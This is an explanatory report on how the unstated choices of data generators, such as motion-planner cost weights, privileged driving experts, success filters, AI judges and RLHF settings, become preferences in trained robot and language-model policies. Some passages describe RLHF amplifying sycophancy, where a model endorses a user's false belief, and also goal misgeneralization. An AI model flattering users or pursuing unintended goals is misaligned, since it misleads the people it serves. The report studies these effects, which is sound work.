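# How a Data Generator's Assumptions Become a Trained Model's Values

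## What is a data generator, and what does it assume?

Engineers train many robots, driving systems and chatbots on computer-generated examples. For instance, a robot arm can learn to imitate movements produced by a path-finding program, and a language model can learn from conversations written by another language model. Whoever builds the program that generates the examples has to decide details that the task leaves open, and the system trained on them can apply those decisions in situations where nobody intended it to.

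Suppose an arm has to carry a cup from a table to a cupboard, and the upright of a shelf stands in the way. The arm can pass it on the left or on the right, and the two routes are equally short and equally safe. A motion planner, an algorithm that searches for a feasible path from a start to a goal, compares paths by their cost and returns the cheapest it finds. In *NovaFlow* (2025), which describes a system for robot manipulation, the cost includes these terms:

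$$10.0\sum_t \|q_t-q_{t-1}\|^2 \;+\; 15.0\sum_{t,j}\max(0,\epsilon-d_{t,j})^2 \;+\; 0.1\sum_t \|q_t-q_{\rm rest}\|^2$$

Here $q_t$ is the arm's joint angles at step $t$, $q_{\rm rest}$ is a default home position, $d_{t,j}$ is the distance to obstacle $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. The weight of 10.0 penalises abrupt motion, the weight of 15.0 penalises coming within the safety margin of an obstacle, and the weight of 0.1 gently pulls the arm towards its home position.

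If the home position lies a little to the left of the shelf, and the smoothness and collision terms are equal for the two routes, the 0.1 weight on squared distance from home decides between them. Suppose that squared distance averages 0.4 more on the right. Over 50 steps, the right-hand route's penalty is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 50 = 2 units higher, so the planner returns the left-hand route every time it runs. A robot trained on ten thousand of these paths receives only examples of going left, without the weight or the reason for it. It may then go left even in a kitchen where people tend to stand to the left of the shelf.

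### The basic terms

The planner in this example is a *data generator*, a program, model or pipeline that produces training examples or labels. If the trained robot also keeps left, keeping left is an *inherited assumption*, a choice that was built into the generator but that the task did not require.

The trained system is called the *policy*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train language models, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to choose an action in a given state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the rule is a probability distribution over possible responses, so the term applies to both the arm and the chatbot.

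*Behaviour cloning* means training a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. *MoMa-NMP* (2026), for example, uses planner-made trajectories as demonstrations to train a neural network that steers a mobile robot that has an arm. The training score measures how closely the policy's predictions match the recorded actions, not whether the policy succeeds at the task.

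For language models, the nearest counterpart is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is further training on example inputs and the outputs the model should give. *Preference data* consist of pairs of responses, each pair labeled with which response is better. Lambert points out that the better response need not be correct, only better than the other one in the pair.

A *teacher* is a system that generates or scores data, and a *student* is a system that learns from that data. The teacher can be much simpler than the student. *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) calls a search algorithm the teacher and the neural network that imitates it the student.

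### Where the unstated choices enter

A data generator's assumptions lie in what it optimises, what information it uses, how it searches or samples, and which of its outputs someone keeps. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) instead sorts simulated robot data by where the virtual world came from, what computes the physics and what supplies the actions. That division suits an engineer checking a simulator, but the four categories above are more useful for tracing a preference back to its origin.

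#### What it optimises

The shelf case depends on the planner's objective. A current planner, *cuRoboV2* (2026), typically minimises a function of smoothness and energy subject to hard constraints: the robot must not hit the scene or itself, must stay within its joint limits and must come to a complete stop. The designer also chooses which requirements to make hard constraints, which the planner can't violate to improve the objective, and which to make penalties, which it can trade off against other terms. *NovaFlow* uses a penalty for collisions. This penalty falls to zero at the edge of the safety margin, so a path that clears a vase by a millimetre more than the margin scores the same on that term as one that clears it by half a metre.

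Engineers often find such weights by trial. *Local Path Planning and Obstacle Avoidance for an Omnicopter Platform* (2026) describes a planner for a flying robot whose weights were tuned empirically. The planner uses one set of weights for ordinary flight and another when an unknown obstacle appears. The second set prioritizes clearance over keeping to the planned path.

When a language model generates the data, the objective is often a text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. In the last step, a model reads the draft answer alongside the relevant section of the company's *constitution*, a written statement of principles for its models, and rewrites the answer to fit that section as closely as it can. A section might call for both frankness and tact without specifying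 how to balance them. The balance in the rewritten answers then comes from the model that rewrote them.

#### What information it uses

In CARLA, a driving simulator, the usual demonstrator is a *privileged expert*, a program that reads the exact position and speed of other vehicles from the simulator. The student has only sensors such as cameras. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the expert brakes for road users hidden behind other objects, so the recording shows a car braking for no visible reason. The expert also drives with thin safety margins, which are harmless with error-free speed readings but dangerous when a student with noisy sensors copies them.

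The Anthropic pipeline has a similar gap. Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt (text given to a model before a conversation starts that tells it how to behave) while a model was generating answers, then removed them before training. The student therefore learns from the answers without seeing the instructions that shaped them. The team did this because it wanted the behaviour without the prompt. But the data also keeps anything else the instructions brought out in the answers, such as a tone or a habit of caution.

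#### How it searches or samples

Zhu and colleagues wanted two robot arms to turn a large cylinder through 180 degrees. They used their own version of a standard method for such problems, the rapidly exploring random tree. At each step, it either tries a new grasp or pushes the cylinder towards a random intermediate pose, with the option chosen at random. Some of its plans move the cylinder away from the goal for a while. The team also wrote a greedy planner, which pushes the cylinder straight towards the goal and changes grasp only when a joint reaches its limit.

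Both planners solve the same small optimisation problem for each push, and both can finish the task. Their demonstrations differ in *action entropy*, which is how widely the demonstrated actions vary in the same situation. So a team can change the student's training data by changing the search method, even if the objective stays the same.

For a language model, much of the sampling consists of choosing situations. Kutasov and colleagues split the constitution into sections and had a model invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. A dataset made this way will contain few trivial requests, few catastrophes, and little on matters the constitution doesn't cover. In another common method, which Lambert describes, a model writes new prompts from a few seed examples, so whoever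 picks the seeds strongly influences what the student will practise.

#### Which outputs someone keeps

MimicGen generates new demonstrations from human ones. It cuts each human demonstration into segments, fits the segments to new object positions, replays the result in simulation and discards the runs that fail. *Physical AI* notes that the remaining data contain few examples of failure or recovery. A model trained on these data may get no example of an arm picking up something it has dropped. Zhu and colleagues also filtered their data, removing any demonstration in which the cylinder left a 0.5 by 0.7 metre area or turned beyond set bounds, because the robots could then no longer reach it.

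For language models, the filter is often another model. For one dataset, Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios that tempt an assistant to reach its goal unethically. They then used an *AI judge*, a model that labels or scores responses in place of a person, to keep only the transcripts in which the assistant did not give in. They also tried filtering by the score of a preference model, a network that predicts which responses people would rate higher, but they think it was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such scenarios. A filter like that adds its own assumptions to those already in the data.

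The same habit can come from any of these places. The robot might keep left because of the rest-position weight. But the planner's map might also have lacked the gap on the right, the search might have started from a rough path that already bent left, or someone might have discarded the right-hand paths because the arm blocked a camera. The recorded paths would look much the same in each case, but each cause would need a different fix.

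### What "value" means for a robot arm

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values broadly, as "systematic preferences". In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) start from the psychologist Milton Rokeach's view that values are standards that guide action and show most clearly under challenge, and turn it into a test for language models. Each scenario offers exactly two actions, each supported by a different value, and the model's choice shows which value prevailed.

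From here on, this report uses *value* in a sense close to both, to mean a consistent preference or trade-off that a policy also shows in situations its training data did not cover. The definition includes new situations because, in situations the data does cover, a policy that has copied a surface pattern behaves the same as one that has learned a general trade-off.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give an example. A healthcare assistant observes that someone keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to practise family medicine. The record fits a preference for being well informed, and it fits a preference for family doctors equally well. To separate the two readings, the benchmark first shows a model choices in which a value and a superficial feature always occur together, then offers a choice that splits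 them: the old value with the new surface, or the new value with the old surface. Across nine models the prediction followed the value in only 30 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. (These models read the examples in a prompt and did no training on them, so the figure says little about what training would do.)

The same design works for the shelf. In the recorded paths, "left" and "close to the home position" always coincide, so we can separate them by remounting the arm with home on the right and running the policy again. If the policy now passes on the right, it has picked up the planner's trade-off, whereas if it still passes on the left, it has copied a habit. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a policy that went left in every building would also meet the definition above, with "left" as the thing preferred. In practice, the useful question is which feature of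 the situation the behaviour follows, because knowing that lets us predict what the policy will do in the next building.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes agents that lose their skills in a new setting and do nothing sensible from agents that keep their abilities but pursue the wrong goal, such as one that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must also be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting. A robot arm's crash into an unfamiliar shelf is therefore not evidence of its values, but passing the shelf on the crowded side is some evidence if the arm could have passed just as smoothly on the empty side.

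A robot arm has no values in the everyday sense. Here the word means a trade-off that an observer can measure, such as speed against clearance. *Autotuning Symbolic Optimization Fabrics for Trajectory Generation* (2023) scores an arm's motion with a weighted sum that includes path length, relative to the straight-line distance to the goal, and clearance, the average distance to the nearest obstacle. Anyone can compute both from a recording, whatever controls the arm. An observer can then measure the trade-off by narrowing a gap a centimetre at a time and noting the width at which the arm starts taking the longer way round, and can compare that width with the one at which the planner does the same.

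Daniel Dennett calls this way of talking the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so helps to predict it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance is a pragmatic strategy and assumes nothing about the system's real nature. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends it for a similar reason, as a way to describe AI systems precisely without large philosophical claims. "Trade-off" could replace "value" throughout, but using "value" lets one test cover arms, cars and chatbots. The definition leaves open whether some language models have values in a richer sense.

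### Why developers use generated data

Developers use data generators mostly because people are expensive and slow. *DATAFARM* (2026), a paper on planner-made data for robots, notes that planning supplies demonstrations that would otherwise need human operators. MimicGen turned about 200 human demonstrations into more than 50,000. For language models, Lambert estimates that collecting human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or even millions, and judges that strong models now write better training answers than most people can supply at scale. The case for replacing human preference labels is more mixed. Academic studies find that AI labels do about as well, but the leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage.

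People can hardly demonstrate some tasks at all. Zhu and colleagues explain that the usual remote-control equipment tracks only a robot's hand or gripper, so an operator has trouble showing the robot how to brace a large object against its forearms or roll a cube between its fingers.

Human data carry assumptions too. According to *Physical AI*, a remote-control rig's delay, its camera view and the effort it demands all shape the movements operators make with it. People who compare chatbot answers tend to favor length, familiar formatting and agreement with their own opinions, and Lambert warns that such biases pass easily into the final model. In a large dataset, the quirks of individual operators partly cancel out, but biases that most people share do not, and neither do the quirks of a program that generated all the data. The program's one advantage over people is that an engineer who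 suspects the rest-position weight can set it to zero and regenerate all ten thousand paths.

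## Why does a learner copy more than the task?

The rest-position weight can affect the robot's behaviour because behaviour cloning scores the policy only on how closely it matches the recorded actions. Training therefore rewards the policy for reproducing any regular pattern in those actions, whether or not the task required it.

### Copying and filtering

The usual score is the negative log-likelihood. For each recorded situation $s$ and action $a$, it adds $-\log \pi(a\mid s)$, where $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action, and training adjusts the network to make the total small. Suppose that in some situation a share $q$ of the recorded paths go left, and the policy goes left with probability $x$. The average loss is

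$$-q\log x-(1-q)\log(1-x),$$

which is smallest at $x=q$. A policy that goes left more or less often than the recordings gets a worse score, even if it delivers every cup.

The recordings are whatever survived the filter. Let $p(a\mid s)$ be the generator's probability of taking action $a$, and $P(\text{keep}\mid s,a)$ the chance that an example with that action stays in the dataset. Bayes' rule then gives the share of each action among the kept examples, which is also the policy that training moves towards:

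$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a\mid s)\,P(\text{keep}\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a'\mid s)\,P(\text{keep}\mid s,a')}$$

Suppose a partly random planner goes left 60% of the time, and a success filter keeps 90% of the left-hand paths and 60% of the right-hand ones. The kept left-hand paths are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of everything generated, and the kept right-hand paths are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so 0.54/0.78, or 69%, of the training data goes left. If the trained robot always takes its most likely action, it goes left every time. The filter therefore adds nine percentage points to the planner's original 60, and the rule for picking an action adds the other 31.

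Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that exact imitation of the successful runs never lowers the success rate, and here it raises the rate from 78% to about 81%. If the left-hand route really is more reliable, the extra lean toward it is an improvement. But the arithmetic would be the same if right-hand runs failed only because the simulated arm blocks the simulated camera, since the proof applies to whatever the filter counts as success. Russo also warns that a common shortcut, keeping runs above some score threshold, can steer the policy away from the true objective.

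In an example from the same paper, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the original policy picks each half the time. After imitating only the successes, the policy picks the better option just 50.5% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if a planner goes left 60% of the time and both sides succeed equally often, the filter leaves that 60% unchanged. So a success filter can't remove a preference that doesn't affect success, and arbitrary preferences usually don't. A filter also can't restore an action the generator never takes, because there are no examples of it to keep.

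The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also describes weighting each action in the loss by how good it was, instead of filtering outright. In the formula, this weight replaces the keep rate. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) describes a baseline that filters repeatedly. A robot attempts the task, the successful attempts go into the training set, and the retrained robot tries again. In the shelf example, each filter pass multiplies the odds of left by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If every round trained only on the latest successes, the share of left-hand paths would go from 60% to 69%, 77%, 84%, 88% and 92% over five rounds. The baseline keeps the original demonstrations and all earlier successes in the training set, which should slow this kind of drift.

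The formula carries over to language models if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The filter is often rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains on the best. Lambert distinguishes keeping the best answer to each prompt from keeping the best answers overall. In his example of five prompts with four answers each, keeping the top five overall would take two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The student would get no training on the kind of question where the scores were lowest.

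All of this assumes plenty of data, a network flexible enough to fit it, and training that runs to the optimum. It also applies only to situations in the data. If a kitchen appears in no recording, the loss has no term for it, and the robot's behavior there depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Averaging two good answers into a bad one

Many robot policies output a single number for each motor command and are trained to minimise the squared difference between that number and the recorded one. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains that this is the same log-likelihood score, assuming that good actions form one bell-shaped cluster. The best single prediction is then the mean of the recorded actions.

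Suppose the left-hand paths pass 30 cm to one side of the shelf's upright, the right-hand paths pass 30 cm to the other, and the arm needs 20 cm to clear it. With an even split, the average path runs straight into the upright. With the 69% split, the average is 0.69 × 30 − 0.31 × 30, or about 11.5 cm to the left, and the arm still hits. No demonstration came near that path. More data wouldn't help, because *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) shows that the distance between the two routes remains as error even for the best possible predictor of this type.

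A robot did exactly this in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), where it had to push a block past an obstacle and the 100 demonstrations were split evenly between going left and going right. Ordinary behaviour cloning pushed the block forward into the obstacle, while a controller that picked whichever next state looked closest to the goal went round it. Results were less dramatic on a real car in *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023), where a squared-error model swerved towards side roads on 89% of passes through three difficult stretches, compared with 33% for a model that could represent several steering choices at once. But the second model did not need fewer human interventions overall, probably because so little of the route offered a real choice.

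Newer policies often generate actions by diffusion, which turns random noise into an action step by step, so different noise can yield left or right. This avoids averaging but brings other problems. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic version for driving could express both turns but was sometimes inconsistent in city traffic without a given route. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth map from noise to actions cannot put much probability on many widely separated choices. To cover them all, the map must either change very sharply between neighbouring noise values or produce some in-between actions that nobody demonstrated.

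The learner hits the shelf because it assumes there is one right action with some scatter around it, while the planner that generated its data uses two. The planner never steers into the upright, so the collision is not an inherited preference. A planner that always goes left avoids the problem, which gives engineers a practical reason to prefer data with an arbitrary choice built in.

### When the generator knows more than the learner

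A privileged expert chooses its action from what the learner observes, $o$, together with something hidden, $h$. The learner has only $o$. The closest it can come to the expert is

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_h P(h\mid o)\,\pi_{\text{expert}}(a\mid o,h),$$

the expert's behaviour averaged over everything the learner cannot observe.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates this with a student that starts in the middle of a line of squares. The goal is at one end, and the expert, which can see it, walks straight there. The student sees only the next square. A sensible student would pick a direction, walk until it saw the end, and turn back if the goal wasn't there. But from the student's position, the expert goes left or right equally often, so the student learns by imitation to choose at random at every step. If the ends are ten squares away, a student without memory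 needs 81 steps on average to see either end, compared with nine if it walked steadily in one direction.

The same arithmetic applies to a driving expert that brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. Suppose 5% of the vans in the simulator hide someone about to step out. All the vans look alike to the student's camera, so the best imitation brakes for a random 5% of them or, if trained with squared error, brakes for every van at a twentieth of the expert's force. Averaging well-informed actions doesn't generally produce a good action for someone less well informed, and a careful driver with the student's view would instead slow down properly for every van.

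How often the student brakes also depends on $P(h\mid o)$, which here is the share of vans that the scenario designer put pedestrians behind. If the designer raises that share to 20% to make the simulation more interesting, the student brakes four times as often, even though the expert's rules haven't changed.

According to *RAIL* (2026), a paper on fitting teachers to their students, this gap disappears if, once we know what the student observes, the teacher's extra information doesn't help us predict the teacher's action. The deleted instructions in Anthropic's pipeline meet that condition if every answer came from the same system prompt, because the hidden part never varied. The student can then copy the prompted behaviour in full. If the developers had rotated several prompts, the student would learn a blend. Where the condition fails, small mismatches can accumulate, because each one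 takes the student further from the situations in the data and makes recovery harder.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

With preference data the learner doesn't imitate a judge's choices directly. In the standard method, training first converts the choices into a numerical reward, then adjusts the policy to earn more of it. The first step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$ and assumes

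$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

Suppose an AI judge picks the more hedged of two otherwise equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model reproduces this rate by scoring the hedged answer higher by $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Collecting more comparisons doesn't shrink this difference, but lets the reward model learn it more accurately. With 10,000 comparisons, the random error on the 55% is about half a percentage point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if distress shifts human raters' labels in a consistent direction, a larger dataset won't necessarily dilute the effect.

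In the second step, the policy maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lambert derives the exact solution for a prompt $x$ and response $y$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

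The reward is divided by $\beta$ before it enters the exponential, so a small $\beta$ magnifies small differences. With $\beta=0.1$, the 0.2 becomes 2, and the odds of a hedged answer rise by a factor of about $e^2$, or 7.4. If the reference model hedged half the time, the new one hedges 88% of the time. In general, the factor is the judge's own odds, 0.55/0.45, raised to the power $1/\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Hedging, starting from 50% | Hedging, starting from 10% |
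|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

Only one cell matches the judge's 55%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines the case $\beta=1$ and finds that the policy reproduces the labelled preference rate only if the reference model was evenly split. It also finds that replacing the KL penalty with another measure of distance does not fix this. If the reference model gives one of the two answers zero probability, the minority view disappears from the policy.

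Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this amplification happens, using a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief as their example. Under light optimisation, the behaviour grows if responses that show it earn a higher average reward than responses that don't. That average is over log-odds rather than the number of comparisons won, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose the judge favours hedged answers 55 to 45 in 95% of comparisons but rejects them 99 to 1 in the other 5%, perhaps where the user asked for a plain yes or no. The average log-odds are then 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 4.6, or roughly −0.04, so hedged answers earn a slightly lower average reward.

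They also tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30 to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't confirm figures like 88%.

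Those figures rest on strong assumptions: one score per response explains the judge's choices, the reward model learns the 0.2 exactly, hedging is uncorrelated with anything else that affects the reward, and the optimiser reaches the optimum. Real training usually stops short of that optimum. Reinforcement learning updates the policy a batch at a time, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that finite data and limited networks could alter the amplification. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, aims at the same solution from a fixed dataset but may not reach it either. However, Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Without it, the formal optimum is to give the highest-scoring answer every time, however small its lead. Those runs mostly use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right, so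 a preference for hedging is less likely to affect the reward.

### Why behaviour does not reveal the objective

If a generator's trade-offs pass into the policy, it would be useful to infer from the policy's behaviour what it is optimising. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, that the behaviour maximises. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the basic difficulty, which is that many reward functions make any given behaviour optimal. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell's heuristic was to choose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

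Some of the ambiguity is harmless. If a planner gets a bonus whenever the arm moves closer to home and an equal penalty whenever it moves away, the bonuses and penalties cancel over a whole path, except for a total that depends only on where the path starts and ends. The planner therefore returns the same paths as before. (NovaFlow's rest-position term is different, because it penalizes every step the arm spends away from home.) Changes of this sort are called potential shaping, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts that rewards that differ only by such a change have the same optimal policies however the environment behaves. Confusing them would therefore not spoil a prediction about an agent that acts optimally.

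Other rewards produce the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in the next. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), calculate how much of the reward is left undetermined when an agent mostly takes good actions, with a known amount of randomness. With 100 states and four actions, the reward has 400 unknown numbers. The four action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the agent's behaviour fixes only 300 of these numbers and leaves 100 free. It doesn't show whether an action is attractive in itself or for where it leads. They resolve this by observing the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future reward, which determines the reward up to an added constant. Remounting the arm with its home position on the right is the same type of experiment.

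But this solution assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. An arm that always goes left might prefer the left and be competent, prefer the right and get it wrong every time, or have no preference and a fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same movements in every environment, so further observation can't tell them apart.

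Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to that length, so "wants X and pursues it" is about as simple as "wants the opposite of X and always fails". The fixed-habit explanation is among the simplest. They also argue that a sensible account of a human is much longer, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. This argument is qualitative, and it seems weaker for a motion planner, whose real explanation is a short cost function and a search routine. Choosing the simplest explanation would therefore favour the wrong answer for a person, but would probably leave a tie for a motion planner.

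Choosing between rewards that explain the behaviour equally well requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People make these assumptions constantly, for example when they assume that an arm knocked over a vase by accident. If a generator is hand-written, an engineer can do better by reading its cost function. A trained network has no such code, so an auditor who wants to do more than predict its behaviour has to assume something about how competent it is.

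The assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods tacitly assume that the demonstrator chooses each action only for its immediate reward. If an arm swings left early to make room for a later turn, such a method would infer that being on the left is itself rewarding.

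## What do robot arms inherit from motion planners and scripts?

The most direct way to test whether a robot inherits a planner's way of doing a task is to change only the planner and keep the task and the network fixed. Zhu and colleagues did this in December 2024 with the two arms and the cylinder. Researchers have found two easily confused effects in this experiment and similar ones since. The robot sometimes copies the planner's approach, but it can also do the task badly because the planner's data are too hard to learn from well.

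### How a random tree makes a path

Engineers use the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) to find some path through a cluttered space quickly. The tree starts at the robot's current position. The planner picks a random point in the space of possible positions, finds the nearest point already in the tree, and grows a short branch from there towards the random point if nothing is in the way. As it repeats this many times, more of the random points land in large unexplored regions, so the tree spreads into them. Once a branch comes close enough to the goal, the planner traces the branches back to the start and returns that route.

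Each point in the tree has one parent, so it has only one route back, and the planner never compares that route with a shorter one. Each stretch of the route heads toward whichever random point the planner drew at that step. The path therefore wanders, and a second run on the same problem usually returns a different path. This matters little to a robot that needs one path right now, but in training data the same situation appears with many different actions.

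In the cylinder task, each point in the tree records where the cylinder is and how the arms are positioned. A typical demonstration had five to ten stretches of pushing, separated by changes of grasp. Zhu and colleagues divided each demonstration into 25 equal intervals and checked when the arms changed grasp. In most intervals of the RRT data, the chance of a grasp change was close to 50%, so a network gets little information from the data about when to let go.

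The labels also don't show which pushes were detours. The team trained the policy to reach any given goal, and labelled each piece of a demonstration with a pose that the cylinder reached later in that piece. A push away from the final goal therefore counts as a correct example of how to get to wherever the push ended.

### Two arms and a cylinder

Zhu and colleagues trained the same diffusion policy, with the same settings, on datasets of four sizes from each planner. They then tested each policy from 100 random starting positions. A run succeeded if the cylinder ended within 10 cm and about 11 degrees of the target.

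| Demonstrations | Trained on RRT plans | Trained on greedy plans |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 100 tests, so the drop from 88% to 84% could be chance, and the RRT policy seems to level off in the mid-80s. It did worse with 5,000 demonstrations than the greedy policy did with 100, even though the RRT data covered slightly more of the workspace. Zhu and colleagues argue that when demonstrations disagree about what to do in a situation, the network needs many examples of it to learn the spread of actions, and it has too few for rarely visited situations. That is consistent with how the gap between the policies narrows, from 55 percentage points at 100 demonstrations to 16 at 5,000.

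These figures measure skill. We can't tell from them whether a robot trained on RRT data also meanders when it succeeds, because the team measured meandering in the planners' demonstrations but only success and final error in the trained policies. The test positions also lay inside the area that the training data covered, so the experiment can't show that the robot learned a value in this report's sense.

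A policy trained on the greedy planner's plans might, for instance, keep a grasp until a joint reaches its limit, even where an earlier change would be safer. An observer could check this by recording the joint angles at each release. The team did notice that the greedy-trained policy sometimes switched between turning the cylinder clockwise and counter-clockwise, and so took longer than necessary. The greedy planner always moves towards the goal, so this switching probably comes from the diffusion policy, which can sample one direction at one moment and the other at the next.

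The policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on real arms. Both failed trials started at the edge of the training area and missed the angle limit by only a few degrees.

### A cube and twenty-four standard orientations

The team's other task was to turn a 6 cm cube to a requested orientation inside a robot hand with 16 joints. Greedy search struggles here because obstacles often block the direct route, and an RRT is slow and inconsistent. They instead used a roadmap planner, which prepares a network of known positions and reuses it for every problem.

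A cube sitting square has 24 standard orientations, since any of its six faces can be on top and it can then face four ways. Any other orientation is within 63 degrees of one of these. The three precomputed moves that connect them are tipping the cube 90 degrees in one direction, turning it 45 degrees left, and turning it 45 degrees right. The planner moves the cube from its starting pose to the nearest standard orientation, follows the shortest route through this network of moves, and makes a small final adjustment to reach the goal. The grasps at each standard orientation also come from a fixed set.

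The roadmap has no move for tipping the cube backward. To undo a tip, the planner has to tip the cube three more times in the same direction, or turn it round, tip it and turn it back, which takes nine moves. A person would just tip it back, but the roadmap can only produce demonstrations of the longer solutions.

Zhu and colleagues trained one policy on 1,000 full demonstrations and another on 5,000 examples of the final adjustment. In simulation, the two policies together succeeded 82% of the time when the goal left the cube flat on the palm and 68% of the time for arbitrary goals. On the real hand, they succeeded in 15 of 24 trials for each type of goal.

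The real hand sometimes took a long series of moves to reach a standard orientation that fewer moves would have reached. The roadmap planner always takes the shortest route, so a faithful copy of it would not do this. The team suspects that the network interpolates wrongly between the goals it saw in training. If so, the robot inherited its moves from the planner, but its poor choice among them is the network's own error. Requesting a backward quarter turn and counting the tips would be a cleaner test of inheritance.

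In the most common failure on the real hand, the cube landed in a position that none of the plans contained, and the policy could not recover. More planning would not easily supply this missing skill, because the planner can't find solutions from arbitrary positions and so can't demonstrate the recoveries.

### Smooth policies from a jerky planner

Few studies measure the same trait in both a planner and the policy trained on it. In an early exception, *Motion Policy Networks*, Fishman, Murali and colleagues (2022) measured smoothness in both. Their network uses a 3D point cloud of the scene to move a seven-joint arm to a target among tabletop objects, cubbyholes and drawers. They trained it on two planners in turn. The "global" planner searches over joint angles, then smooths the path with a partly random routine. The "hybrid" planner first finds a path for the gripper as if no arm were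 attached, then uses a deterministic controller to make the arm follow.

By the team's threshold, 51% of the global planner's paths were smooth, compared with 99% of the hybrid planner's. For the policies trained on those paths, 90% and 94% were smooth. The gap probably narrowed because of the averaging described in the previous section. This network outputs a single movement at each step, so jerks in random directions largely cancel out. The team also discarded the most erratic paths before training, which may account for some of the improvement.

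The same averaging probably made the robot hit obstacles. The team had discarded every planned path with a collision, so neither dataset contained any. But on problems that both planners could solve, the policy trained on the global planner hit an obstacle 13.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the other policy, even though it had seen twice as many demonstrations (6.54 million against 3.27 million). Fishman and colleagues attribute the collisions to the global planner's inconsistency. Nothing in the data favoured touching obstacles, so this is another loss of skill.

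They then trained a third policy on 3.27 million paths from each planner. On the harder problems, the ones the global planner could solve, it collided 18.6% of the time, compared with 21.9% and 11.0% for the policies trained on only one planner's paths. The team describes the third policy's behaviour as essentially an average of the other two. Mixing the planners' data didn't cancel their faults in this experiment.

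Another difference between the two planners looks more like a trade-off. The global planner looks for short paths in joint angles, while the hybrid planner looks for short paths of the gripper. On the test problems, the hybrid planner's gripper travelled 57 cm and turned through 95 degrees on average, against 61 cm and 113 degrees for the global planner. Fishman and colleagues report these measurements only for the planners. Measuring the policies in the same way would show whether they inherited this difference.

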